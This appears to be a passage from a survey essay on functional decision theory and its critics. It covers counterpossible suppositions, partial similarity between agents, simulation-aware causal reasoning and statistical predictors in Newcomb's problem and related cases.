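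In the same paper, Gallow uses "causal decision theory" for any theory that combines the agent's beliefs and desires with a function describing what would happen if she acted. He requires that supposing an act makes it certain that she performs it. This requirement excludes FDT in the blackmail case if her options are acts, but it doesn't exclude FDT's choice of the left box, since one could let "what would happen" include a different prediction. Gallow thinks, however, that anyone who deserves to be called a causalist should regard the apparent reason to choose the left box as an illusion. Leaning towards the left box gives the agent evidence that the boxes hold $100, but she has no control over what they hold.

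He suggests viewing the choice as a friend who can see into both boxes would. Suppose that each box contains $100 and that the agent would pay up to $90 for the left one, as she would under EDT or FDT. The friend would see her giving up money for a box that is no better than the other. A supporter of FDT would answer that the friend treats as fixed an amount that depends on the agent's decision function, much as the dominance argument does in Newcomb's problem. The supporter of FDT would pay for the left box and a follower of narrow CDT would not, even if they agreed to call both theories causal.

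## 2018 to 2026: Whether an agent can suppose that its algorithm gave another output

Suppose that an agent's decision function returns "one box" for Newcomb's problem. To compare her options under FDT, she must also consider what would happen if it returned "both boxes". But a mathematical function is a pattern of inputs and outputs, so a function that returned "both boxes" for the same input would be a different one. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, there is no possible world in which her function returns "both boxes", just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. Some critics think that FDT makes no recommendations unless it has a satisfactory account of such counterpossibles.

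### What follows from a false statement

Mathematicians seem to suppose impossible things whenever they argue by contradiction. For example, if there were a largest prime, multiplying all the primes together and adding 1 would give a number that no prime divides. That number would therefore itself be a prime, larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept each of these steps and conclude that there is no largest prime. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows mathematically from A, even if B is a contradiction.

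If FDT's suppositions work like this, the theory has a problem, because every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent who can prove that her function returns "one box" can infer that either it returns "one box" or box B contains a million. If she then supposes that it does not return "one box", she can conclude that box B contains a million. By the same steps she can conclude that the box is empty or, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square. The proof-based agents in the five-and-ten problem face a version of the same difficulty.

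Yudkowsky and Soares instead cite mathematicians' success in reasoning about unproved conjectures. They add that the agent may not need a general theory of counterpossibles, since she only has to know how things like predictions would change if her function returned a different output.

As with Yudkowsky's earlier theory, the comparison works only while the agent doesn't know her output. But an agent who follows FDT can work out that her function returns "one box". When she supposes that it returns "both boxes", she is more like someone who has read the proof of a theorem and still supposes that the theorem is false. Mathematicians have no method for deciding which consequences she should then accept.

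Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that the agent's hypothetical scenarios have to be possible worlds. They compare these scenarios to notes on scratch paper, "transient, useful, and possibly quite representationally thin". The agent could write down that her function returns "both boxes", that the predictor foresaw this, and that box B is empty, and then stop before she derives anything absurd. People probably do reason about predictors in this way. But she has to know already that "box B is empty" belongs in her notes. She can't learn this from arithmetic, because the same supposition also implies that box B is full.

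One might instead look for the closest impossible world in which the function has a different output. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that this gives the answers FDT needs. When he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is false, either mathematics as a whole is different or every mathematical statement is true. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms or electrons, and therefore no boxes of money. A defender of FDT can answer that an impossible world need not obey logic, so changing one output need not change the rest of arithmetic. But then the defender needs something other than logic to determine what else is true in that world.

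Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Yudkowsky's charge that CDT's suppositions are no better, because a follower of CDT imagines changing her act while holding fixed what her decision function does. Schwarz rejects this description in a passage quoted in Bentham's Bulldog's *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He says that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines her decision function outputting one-boxing. He also says that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms all formulated CDT without impossible propositions.

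This does not commit Schwarz to the same falsehood as a follower of FDT. Lewis's small miracle stops the agent's brain from carrying out its actual function, which breaks a law of nature but no law of arithmetic. CDT's scenarios may be the wrong ones to consider, but unlike FDT's, they don't require arithmetic to be false.

### Whether the revised credences are probabilities

Even if the agent can avoid deriving absurdities, her credences may no longer obey the rules of probability. Suppose she is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic and of her own source code, which together entail that her function returns "one box". To be coherent, she must also be certain of whatever the axioms and the code entail, so she must give "one box" a credence of 1. When she supposes that her function returns "both boxes", she must give that output a credence of 1 too, while still being certain of the axioms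 and the code. The two outputs exclude each other, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 2.

She could restore coherence by giving up one of her certainties. Schwarz thinks she can't give up the axioms, because if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, she can't rely on anything else in her calculation. If she gives up her certainty about the source code, she can make the supposition, but she is then supposing that she has a different function.

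This bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT. If the options are acts, the blackmail case already violates the theorem's requirement of certainty. Schwarz argues that counterpossible suppositions also violate the theorem's requirement of coherent credences.

The graphs in *Functional Decision Theory* provide a partial defence. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent sets the output to "both boxes", box B has a 0.01 probability of being full and a 0.99 probability of being empty, which add up to 1. Even if the graph also had variables for the axioms and the source code, the do-operator would cut the arrows from them to the output, and the probabilities would still add up to 1. These probabilities are coherent if the variables are only labels, but not if the labels stand for statements with their usual logical relations, because the agent then gives a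 probability of 1 to a combination that logic rules out. So whether Joyce's theorem applies depends partly on what the agent's statements mean when she supposes them.

Schwarz also asks which of the function's other outputs stay fixed when an agent supposes that one of them is different. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that an event happened differently at a particular time and place. But a claim about what FDT returns for a given input has no time or place, and it concerns everyone who uses FDT. If changing one output can change others, an agent may have to choose an act in one problem because a different act has advantages in another.

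Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and nobody has predicted her choice. Elsewhere, a rival who also follows FDT is about to take the larger of two prizes and leave her the smaller. If FDT would have favoured smaller sums in general had it returned "$5" for her problem, then the rival would have left her the larger prize, and she should take the $5. FDT's equation avoids this by setting one variable for one input and leaving the outputs for other inputs unchanged unless an arrow connects them. That is a sensible way to draw the graph, but a real decision function uses one method of calculation for many inputs, and it doesn't follow mathematically that it would have gone wrong on only one of them.

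### Kocurek's two readings

Kocurek, who accepts CDT, argues that FDT often doesn't need counterpossibles, and that the problem can be solved when it does. The first claim depends on an ambiguity in phrases like "the agent's algorithm". The number of planets, which is eight, could have been nine, because there could have been another planet, but the number eight could not have been nine. Similarly, "the agent's algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm she has in the situation under discussion (the *de dicto* reading) or the particular function she actually has (the *de re* reading).

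On the *de dicto* reading, it is perfectly possible for her algorithm to return "both boxes", since she could have had a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that FDT's supporters want, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. It also suits people better, because most of them don't know which function describes how they decide. The *de re* reading matters only to an agent who is certain that a particular function f describes her. Kocurek states the condition, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, roughly as follows:

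- P(her algorithm is f ‖ her algorithm ranks a highest) = 1
- P(her algorithm is f ‖ f ranks a highest) = 1

The double bar again marks what the agent supposes. The condition is that she remains certain she has f even when she supposes that it gives an output it does not give. Given this condition and a few further assumptions, such as that her revised credences are still probabilities, the two readings agree, and she can no longer avoid counterpossibles.

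Kocurek thinks few people meet this condition. Someone might meet it by learning her algorithm from years of therapy or from brain scans, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which Kocurek notes are the agents FDT's developers originally had in mind. The condition also conflicts with a common principle about counterpossibles, that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Under that principle, an agent who supposes that her algorithm returned "both boxes" should imagine having another algorithm before she imagines that mathematics is different.

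Schwarz had similarly suggested that, instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood, the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, and he sees no reason why it should matter if they don't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected this kind of substitute because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, so imagining a different function would not change the prediction.

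Their argument assumes that the predictor would have modelled the same function whatever kind of agent it met. In the ordinary story the predictor examines the agent, so it would have found a different function in a different kind of agent and made a different prediction. The agent can therefore suppose that she is a one-boxer, and on that supposition give a full box a probability of 0.99, without supposing anything impossible. The difficulty returns if she has a twin who was not copied from her. If she had been the kind of agent who defects, the twin would still have been the kind who cooperates, unless she holds their likeness fixed. Leslie held it fixed, but the agent can suppose that she is a different kind of agent without doing so.

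The substitute also has to handle the smoking lesion case. If the lesion makes people the kind of agents who smoke, an agent's supposition "if I were that kind of agent" can be read to imply that she would have had the lesion. To avoid this, she must suppose that she is that kind of agent without inferring what caused it. She is then close to the agent in the last section who follows CDT without updating and chooses a policy by what it would influence. That makes the theory easier to state but less of a rival to CDT.

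For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek describes three families of theories. One adds impossible worlds to Lewis's ordering of worlds by similarity. Another extends causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, much as FDT does. The third, which he has helped develop, treats a counterpossible as a supposition about how to interpret words. Someone who wonders what would be true if a law of logic failed can consider an interpretation that makes the sentence "This law fails" true.

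This is how he answers the worry about probabilities. If an agent supposes "A and not A", she should give both A and "not A" a probability of 1, but the ordinary rules require the probability of "not A" to be 1 minus the probability of A. Kocurek replies that "not" is doing two jobs. The agent uses it in her own reasoning, where her supposition may have changed its meaning, while the theorist uses it to state the rules of probability, where it keeps its classical meaning. If "¬" and "∧" are the agent's "not" and "and", and "−" and "∩" are the theorist's, then after the supposition:

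- P(A ∧ ¬A) = 1
- P(A ∩ −A) = 0

A single, classically coherent probability function can satisfy both equations. It assigns probabilities over pairs of a possible world and an interpretation of the agent's words. The sentence "My function returns 'both boxes'" is true at some of these pairs, so it can have a probability of 1.

Kocurek's answer resolves the objection that the credences must be incoherent. It also removes one of Schwarz's two obstacles to Joyce's theorem, provided that the agent's preferences extend to these pairs and satisfy Joyce's other axioms. The other obstacle, the requirement of certainty, needs a different solution, such as having the agent choose among policies. Even then, the theorem would not support FDT over its rivals, because it does not determine which of the permitted ways of supposing is rational.

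The remaining question is which pairs count. An agent can interpret "my function returns 'both boxes'" so that the prediction changes with it, or so that it does not. Kocurek says that only some interpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, but he acknowledges that the problem in a sense "lingers". He suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings or graphs bring them the most utility in typical situations. But scoring a graph this way requires deciding whether to compare agents with different algorithms or different acts by the same agent, and supporters of FDT and CDT disagree about that too.

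### Which systems run the same algorithm

FDT also requires a fact about which things in the world compute the agent's function. MacAskill argues that there is no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the result, so the two run different algorithms. If it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. He thinks that physically there are just two machines, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret their displays.

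Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on how one interprets the simulation's symbols. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation runs the algorithm and both boxes if it doesn't.

One reply is that the notation makes no difference to the decision. Since the two displays differ only by a minus sign, an agent who supposes that the ordinary calculator shows 7336 can infer that the foreign one shows −7336, whatever people there take this to mean. She can make the same kind of inference about a simulation, even if its screen prints "2" when the simulated agent takes one box.

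If any relabelling is allowed, however, far too many things will match the agent. For example, if a lamp happens to be on when she takes one box, and "on" is taken to mean "one box", the lamp has given the same output as she has. Ruling out the lamp requires asking what it would have done with other inputs. On ten inputs with two possible outputs each, and with the labels fixed in advance, a device that answers at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching her every time. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay similarly cites David Chalmers's account of computation, on which a system implements an algorithm only if its parts are causally organised in the right way. The reader concludes that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

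MacAskill anticipated this kind of account but still worried that a physical process may run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction, and the economic differences could outweigh what she cares about in the decision. A strict account of computation makes such accidents unlikely, but it gives her no reason to ignore one if it occurred. An FDT agent might accept such an accident, as she accepts that aliens could independently have written her algorithm.

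### Twins who are only partly alike

Most of the systems that matter to an agent are at best roughly similar to her. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin runs the agent's function with probability p, and otherwise acts independently and cooperates with probability c. The expected payoffs under FDT are:

- cooperate: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × c × $1,000,000
- defect: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × (c × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

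Whatever c is, cooperating is better by p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive if p is greater than 0.001. It is harder to say what p measures.

In some cases p is an ordinary probability. If the organisers choose the other player at random from a hundred people, one of whom is an exact copy of the agent, p is 0.01 and cooperating is worth $9,000 more. An agent can know this without any theory of similarity between different algorithms.

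Now suppose that the other player is her brother. In similar games they have made the same choice 60% of the time, and each of them cooperates in half of the games. If he runs her function in a fraction p of the games and otherwise acts independently, their rate of agreement is p + (1 − p)/2, so p is 0.2. Cooperating is then worth $199,000 more. But perhaps they agree only because they inherited the same temperament, and his choice doesn't depend on her function at all. Then p is 0, and cooperating costs her $1,000. Both explanations fit the same record of choices. With these payoffs, any rate of agreement above 50.05% would be enough to make her cooperate if all agreement beyond 50% counted as subjunctive dependence. Her decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the similarity is of the right kind, rather than on how strong it is.

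Bentham's Bulldog uses cases like the brother to argue that FDT is "not even wrong", because it gives no definite advice that could be mistaken. An agent's function could not have had another output, so Bentham's Bulldog questions whether there is any fact about what a slightly different function would have output if it had. A predictor's model is rarely an exact simulation, so on this view FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem.

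One could try to define p by what the agent would expect other systems to do if she learned that her algorithm returned a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into EDT without updating. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at the gene. If the agent learned that her algorithm returned "one box", she would think she probably lacked the gene and that box B was probably full. So she would take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend both.

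The agent could consult only her expectations about other algorithms, since a gene is not an algorithm. The essay responds with a case in which a program checks whether people have a lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The program's output is evidence about the agent's output, so she would refrain from smoking even though her choice has no influence on the program. FDT therefore needs a measure of dependence between algorithms that is not simply correlation.

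This is a serious objection to FDT as a general theory, but the claim that FDT never gives advice is too strong. The essay makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, and that exception covers the lottery with one exact copy. Proofs can also link programs that are not copies, such as two translations of one program into different languages. The reader who cited Chalmers objected to the phrase "devoid of genuine content" because one can reject a theory in its present form and still find important ideas in it. Other defenders point out that CDT relies on notions like the closest possible world, which nobody has fully defined either. That is fair, but experiments can settle many disputes about causes, and nothing comparable can settle disputes about p.

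MacAskill raises a related objection about gradual change. In one case, a physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in that box. FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, someone looks at the process, works out what the person will do, and puts the money in the box accordingly. Here FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. A series of observers, each understanding the process slightly better than the last, connects the two cases, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change should reverse the correct choice.

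Any rule for choosing between two options has to switch somewhere, and EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But the difference between the expected payoffs shrinks gradually to zero before it changes sign. FDT could behave the same way if dependence came in degrees and p rose slowly along the series. If instead something either runs the agent's algorithm or does not, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars in a single step. MacAskill's objection therefore gives supporters of FDT another reason to want a theory of partial similarity.

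### Versions that avoid impossible suppositions

A simple alternative is to say that something depends on the agent's algorithm if it would change if someone edited her source code. Such edits are possible, and their results are ordinary causal effects, so an agent who chooses among edits by their results is applying CDT to policies.

Like the agent who rewrote her own decision rule, she should defect against a copy made before the edit. To recommend cooperation, the theory would have to suppose that every matching program is edited at once. It would then no longer be CDT over policies, since no single choice she makes edits them all. It would also need a list of the matching programs, which raises MacAskill's question again.

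In a pragmatic version of FDT from 2026, the agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much value she expects from it. She then looks for systems whose inputs and outputs match hers under some relabelling. She can compare source code, search for an input on which two programs disagree, or run trials on a supposed predictor. If she finds a match, she supposes that her choice of policy also sets the matching system's policy, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She adopts the best policy she finds if it is worth more than CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT. She ignores genes and lesions because she has no reason to think they would still match her if she chose differently.

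This replaces a theory of impossible worlds with an instruction to set two policies together. The instruction is clear, but its comparison with CDT has a flaw. Suppose the agent knows that her twin is an exact copy, so q is 1, and expects the twin to cooperate. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 if her choice sets the twin's. CDT recommends defecting and values it at $1,001,000, because it holds the twin's cooperation fixed. Since $1,001,000 is more, she defects, and so does her copy. To avoid this, she must also assume that the twin's choice matches hers when she evaluates defecting, which lowers its value to $1,000. With that correction, q plays the role of p, and she cooperates if q is greater than 0.001.

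The corrected version has CDT's form, with a joint option in which the agent and everything that matches her follow the same policy. It differs from narrow CDT over policies because her adopting a policy doesn't cause her twin to adopt it. Tests can show that two systems give the same outputs on the same inputs, but not that the agent is right to treat both outputs as hers to choose. A causal decision theorist could accept every test result and still defect.

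A third approach builds the link into the agent's model of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that learns from rewards. When the program has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it keeps all of them and chooses the policy with the best worst case. It can also use a different model of the world for each policy it considers, so it doesn't have to assume that its surroundings would be the same under every policy.

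In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to one-box. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which may be random, and has an accuracy of a. The two extreme policies have these expected payoffs:

- always one box: a × $10
- always both boxes: (1 − a) × $10 + $1

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing if a is greater than 0.55. At exactly 0.55, both policies are worth $5.50, as is any random mixture of them. The threshold is higher than in the usual problem because the large prize is only ten times the small one. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

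Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box for the right reason, whereas a follower of EDT does so without modelling the causal structure accurately. But they gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so its worst-case rule reduced to ordinary expected value. The result follows from letting the prediction vary with the policy, and any agent that maximised expected value over policies with the same model would make the same choices.

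In this experiment, that is CDT over policies. The program passes its policy to the simulated environment, which uses it to make the prediction, so the policy causes the prediction. Aryal and colleagues also describe a learning rule that keeps a record of the value of possibilities the agent has ruled out. This resembles Dai's refusal to update, but it has no effect here because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. If the other player were a twin running a separate copy of the program, with no access to the agent's policy, the agent would cooperate only if its designers had written a world model in which the twin's policy varied with the agent's. The designers would then have had to decide for themselves whether the two were alike in the relevant way.

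## The 2000s to 2026: Causal reasoning by an agent who may be a simulation

A causal decision theorist may be able to justify taking one box without using policies or logical graphs. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation of the agent that is detailed enough to be conscious and to have the same experiences as her. Someone looking at the two boxes then can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box and will put the million in only if she leaves the thousand. In that case, her choice causes the prediction in the ordinary sense, without backward causation. Spohn also gave a causal argument for taking one box, but his relies on a decision the agent made earlier rather than the choice she is making now.

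Lewis came close to this argument in 1979, when he called simulation by a replica the best way to predict a chooser. Neal finds it strange that several writers have discussed such replicas without noticing that the chooser might be one. The earliest treatment he cites is Aaronson's (2005) blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal made the argument himself a year later in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He also answers the argument that a friend who can see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes. Neal replies that if the agent is a simulation and her friend is not, nobody is there to advise her, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will tell her to take only the opaque box.

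### The causal calculation

A belief about which of several similar individuals one is, such as the real chooser or the simulation, is a self-locating belief. The agent's payoffs now depend on who she is and on what her counterpart does. The sums below all go to the real person:

| | She is real, simulation took one box | She is real, simulation took both | She is simulated, real person will take one box | She is simulated, real person will take both |
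|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every case, so the dominance argument fails. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing gains her an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 through its effect on the prediction and costs her an expected 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 in forgone cash. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, which has the higher expected value by $499,500. It would recommend the same for any credence in being the simulation above about 0.1%.

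The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this calculation. It does under EDT, where Neal shows that the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, that is about twice CDT's figure, because an agent who follows EDT also counts her own one-boxing as evidence that her counterpart one-boxes. An agent who follows CDT holds her counterpart's choice fixed. She takes one box because she can't tell which of the two she is, not because they choose alike.

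The same reasoning extends to transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor shows the simulation a full box and fills the real one if and only if the simulation leaves the $1,000. An agent who sees the full box and expects to take only that box gives herself an even chance of being the simulation. If she is, one-boxing gets the real person $1,000,000 rather than $1,000, so its expected advantage is 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000. If she expects to take both, the real person would see an empty box, so seeing a full one means that she is the simulation, and the advantage of one-boxing is even larger. She therefore takes one box while conditioning on what she sees, whereas FDT reaches this verdict only by not conditioning on it.

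This argument depends on the simulation being conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone who thinks a detailed simulation would have no experiences knows that she is not one, and Neal agrees that she should take both boxes. The simulation must also be convincing. If the simulated person could notice flaws in her surroundings, she would take one box, while the real person would find no flaws and take both, so the predictor would often be wrong. Neal sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, though he admits it would be a serious worry in reality.

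He also doubts that anyone could reliably simulate every human chooser. Quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, and small errors could change the choice of someone whose thoughts depend on a stray memory. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that a predictor who did know a brain's quantum state would need to calculate only the probability of each choice. But that calculation need not produce anyone who might wonder whether she is a simulation.

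### Whose money the simulation wants

When Aaronson returned to Newcomb's problem in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated chooser would find on opening the box, and another asked why the predictor would not end the simulation at that point. A simulated agent will never spend the million, so the argument works only if she wants the real person to have it. Otherwise, her choice affects nothing she cares about if she is simulated. She should then decide as if she were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

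Neal thinks that such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that it isn't her. He even doubts that it is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about herself as she is now would have no reason to care about her own future. But this overlooks a difference between the two cases, since a person's future self will remember her present one and continue her life, while the real chooser does not continue the simulation's life. A forum essay, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, also assumes that the simulation cares about the real person, but acknowledges that the theory may fail at this point. It adds that a designer would at least want to build this concern into an agent.

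With an even chance of being simulated, the agent should take one box if she values a dollar for the real person only slightly, at more than 0.1% of a dollar for herself. But Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that participants have no motive to affect what another participant receives. He therefore has to treat the simulation's concern for the real person as a form of self-interest. He also allows that uncertainty about whether one is real may violate the definition, in which case he would say that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

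### Credence in being the simulation

The even odds are natural if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor who tosses a coin to decide whether to run one. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation chooses. On heads, the predictor guesses at random, which makes the predictions right 75% of the time overall. The agent therefore makes one choice on heads and two on tails, one real and one simulated.

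There are two standard ways to assign credences in such cases. "Halfing" starts from the fact that the agent faces the boxes at least once however the coin lands, so facing them tells her nothing about the coin. She gives tails a credence of 1/2 and divides it between the two tails positions, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirding" gives equal credence to all three positions, so it is 1/3. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one box either way:

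- halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 in favour of one box
- thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $332,667 in favour of one box

The choice between them matters if the large prize is smaller. Suppose that it is $2,500. Judged before the coin toss, a policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and a policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. But an agent at the boxes who follows CDT now calculates:

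- halfing: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125, so she takes both
- thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $167, so she takes one

Thirding matches the best policy here because it gives extra weight to tails, where the agent chooses twice, in proportion to the number of choices. The causal effect of one choice, averaged over the places she might be, then has the same sign as the effect of changing all her choices together. So whether CDT matches a theory that selects policies can depend on a dispute about probability rather than causation.

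### Several simulations

If single simulations are unreliable, the predictor might run three and go by the majority. Neal analyses the case in which the agent can randomise and expects all her counterparts to one-box with the same probability p as she does. The probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real person therefore expects:

$1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p)

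This is highest when p is about 0.99983. The gain over always taking one box is about eight cents, because an occasional extra $1,000 slightly outweighs the tiny risk that two simulations take both boxes in the same run.

The agent reaches the same probability by causal reasoning from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is:

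3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

At the best value of p this is zero, so she has no reason to regret whichever choice the randomising produces. She would want to take both boxes more often if p were any higher, and less often if it were slightly lower. Neal concludes that one should not treat the real and simulated participants as a single person who must always make the same choice.

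His formula also implies that an agent who is virtually certain that all her counterparts will take both boxes should take both boxes too. She expects the other two simulations to agree, so her own vote would change nothing and one-boxing has an expected cost of $250. She leaves with $1,000 and never finds a causal reason to do otherwise, although everyone in her position would get about a million dollars if they all changed together. This happens only if she is more than 99.98% sure that her counterparts will take both boxes, but a convinced two-boxer may be that sure.

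It is easier to fall into the trap in a blackmail case. Suppose that the blackmailer from the earlier example accurately simulates how the agent would respond to a demand for $1,000, and sends a real demand only if the simulation pays. If the agent receives a demand and expects that she and her counterpart would both pay, she has an even chance of being either. Refusing saves the real person $1,000 if she is the simulation and costs an extra $9,000 if she is real, so she does better by $4,000 on average if she pays, as she expected to. If she instead expects both of them to refuse, she can infer that the real person never gets a demand. She must then be the simulation, so she should refuse, again as she expected.

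FDT recommends refusing, regardless of what the agent expected at the start. A causal decision theorist could add a rule for choosing between the two stable answers. In a related betting problem, Neal follows Arntzenius and prefers the stable answer with the higher expected payoff, which here would be to refuse. But applying this rule means comparing the outcome if the agent and her counterpart both pay with the outcome if both refuse, and neither of them can bring about that change alone. An agent who follows the added rule is therefore doing something close to what FDT recommends.

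### Predictors who use statistics

A predictor who is right 70% or 80% of the time doesn't need to simulate anyone. Neal describes one who sorts people into groups by traits such as education or brain volume and knows how often people in each group take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the rest are in a group where 55% do. The predictor fills the box for everyone in the second group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first. The predictions are then right 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

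To collect the statistics, the predictor would have to deceive early participants by telling them that the predictions were already accurate, then watch what they did and adjust the stated accuracy until it became true. Neal regards the difficulties as practical. He points to an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 65% of 40 participants took one box after hearing that a computer program had predicted their choice. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. The rule would probably be less accurate with new people, since Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 participants.

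The scheme poses Newcomb's problem only if the agent's choice gives her evidence about the prediction. If she knew her group and how often the predictor filled the box for it, her choice would give her no further evidence, and even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her group, or has little idea how people in it choose, she can rationally remain about 77% sure that the predictor has foreseen whichever act she performs. Neal concedes that her private knowledge of herself could change that confidence.

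Nobody in this scheme has run a simulation, so the agent knows that she is real, and CDT recommends both boxes. Neal's figures for the two groups imply these average winnings:

| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | about $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers are far richer overall, but within each group two-boxers are $1,000 richer, because the predictor treats everyone in a group alike. One-boxers are richer overall only because more of them belong to the group whose boxes the predictor fills, and taking one box doesn't put anyone in that group.

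Neal builds up to this verdict with an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box and leaves every opaque box empty if most would take both. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. An agent who thinks the two equally likely and considers herself typical becomes 80% sure that the opaque box is full if she takes only that box, so EDT assigns an expected value of $800,000 to one-boxing and $201,000 to two-boxing. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer does not apply.

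A defender of EDT can still reject the inference from the case where an agent knows her group to the case where she doesn't. Neal describes an agent who may pay to learn whether she has a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. Under EDT, she pays, and then smokes regardless of what she learns. Neal finds this clearly irrational. He quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, who answers a similar objection by saying that the agent faces a different problem once she has the information, because her act is no longer a symptom of anything. Neither Neal nor Ahmed has an argument that the other must accept, but the table does show that one-boxers' high winnings need not result from choosing well.

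### What FDT says about statistical prediction

A predictor who sorts people into groups has no model of the agent's reasoning, so Neal suggests that FDT may recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. This agrees with Levinstein and Soares's verdict on the predictor who looks only at eye colour. But Neal notes that FDT then loses one of its main selling points, since its followers would win as little money from the statistical predictor as followers of CDT do.

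Neal also considers the opposite answer. The predictor's statistics come from earlier participants, who had their own decision functions. If an agent supposes that her function returns "one box", she might suppose that some of those people took one box too, which would change the statistics and perhaps the prediction about her. He calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and leaves the question open.

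Levinstein and Soares's method of averaging over graphs makes it hard for an FDT agent to dismiss the idea. She should take one box if she gives more than about 0.2% probability to a graph on which all of the predictor's 77% accuracy comes from dependence on her function, even if she gives the rest of her probability to graphs with no such dependence.

### Predictors who reason, and twins

Neal thinks FDT is superfluous when the predictor uses a conscious simulation, because CDT already recommends taking one box. He finds it hard to say whether a model could be too good to count as mere statistics without being conscious. A predictor who reasons about the agent seems to have such a model. Someone who has read all of an agent's essays defending CDT could work out in a minute that she will take both boxes, without creating anyone who has her experiences. A mathematician could likewise prove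 what a program will return without running it. Such predictions can depend on the agent's decision function in FDT's sense, but an agent facing the boxes has no reason to think she is part of the predictor's reasoning.

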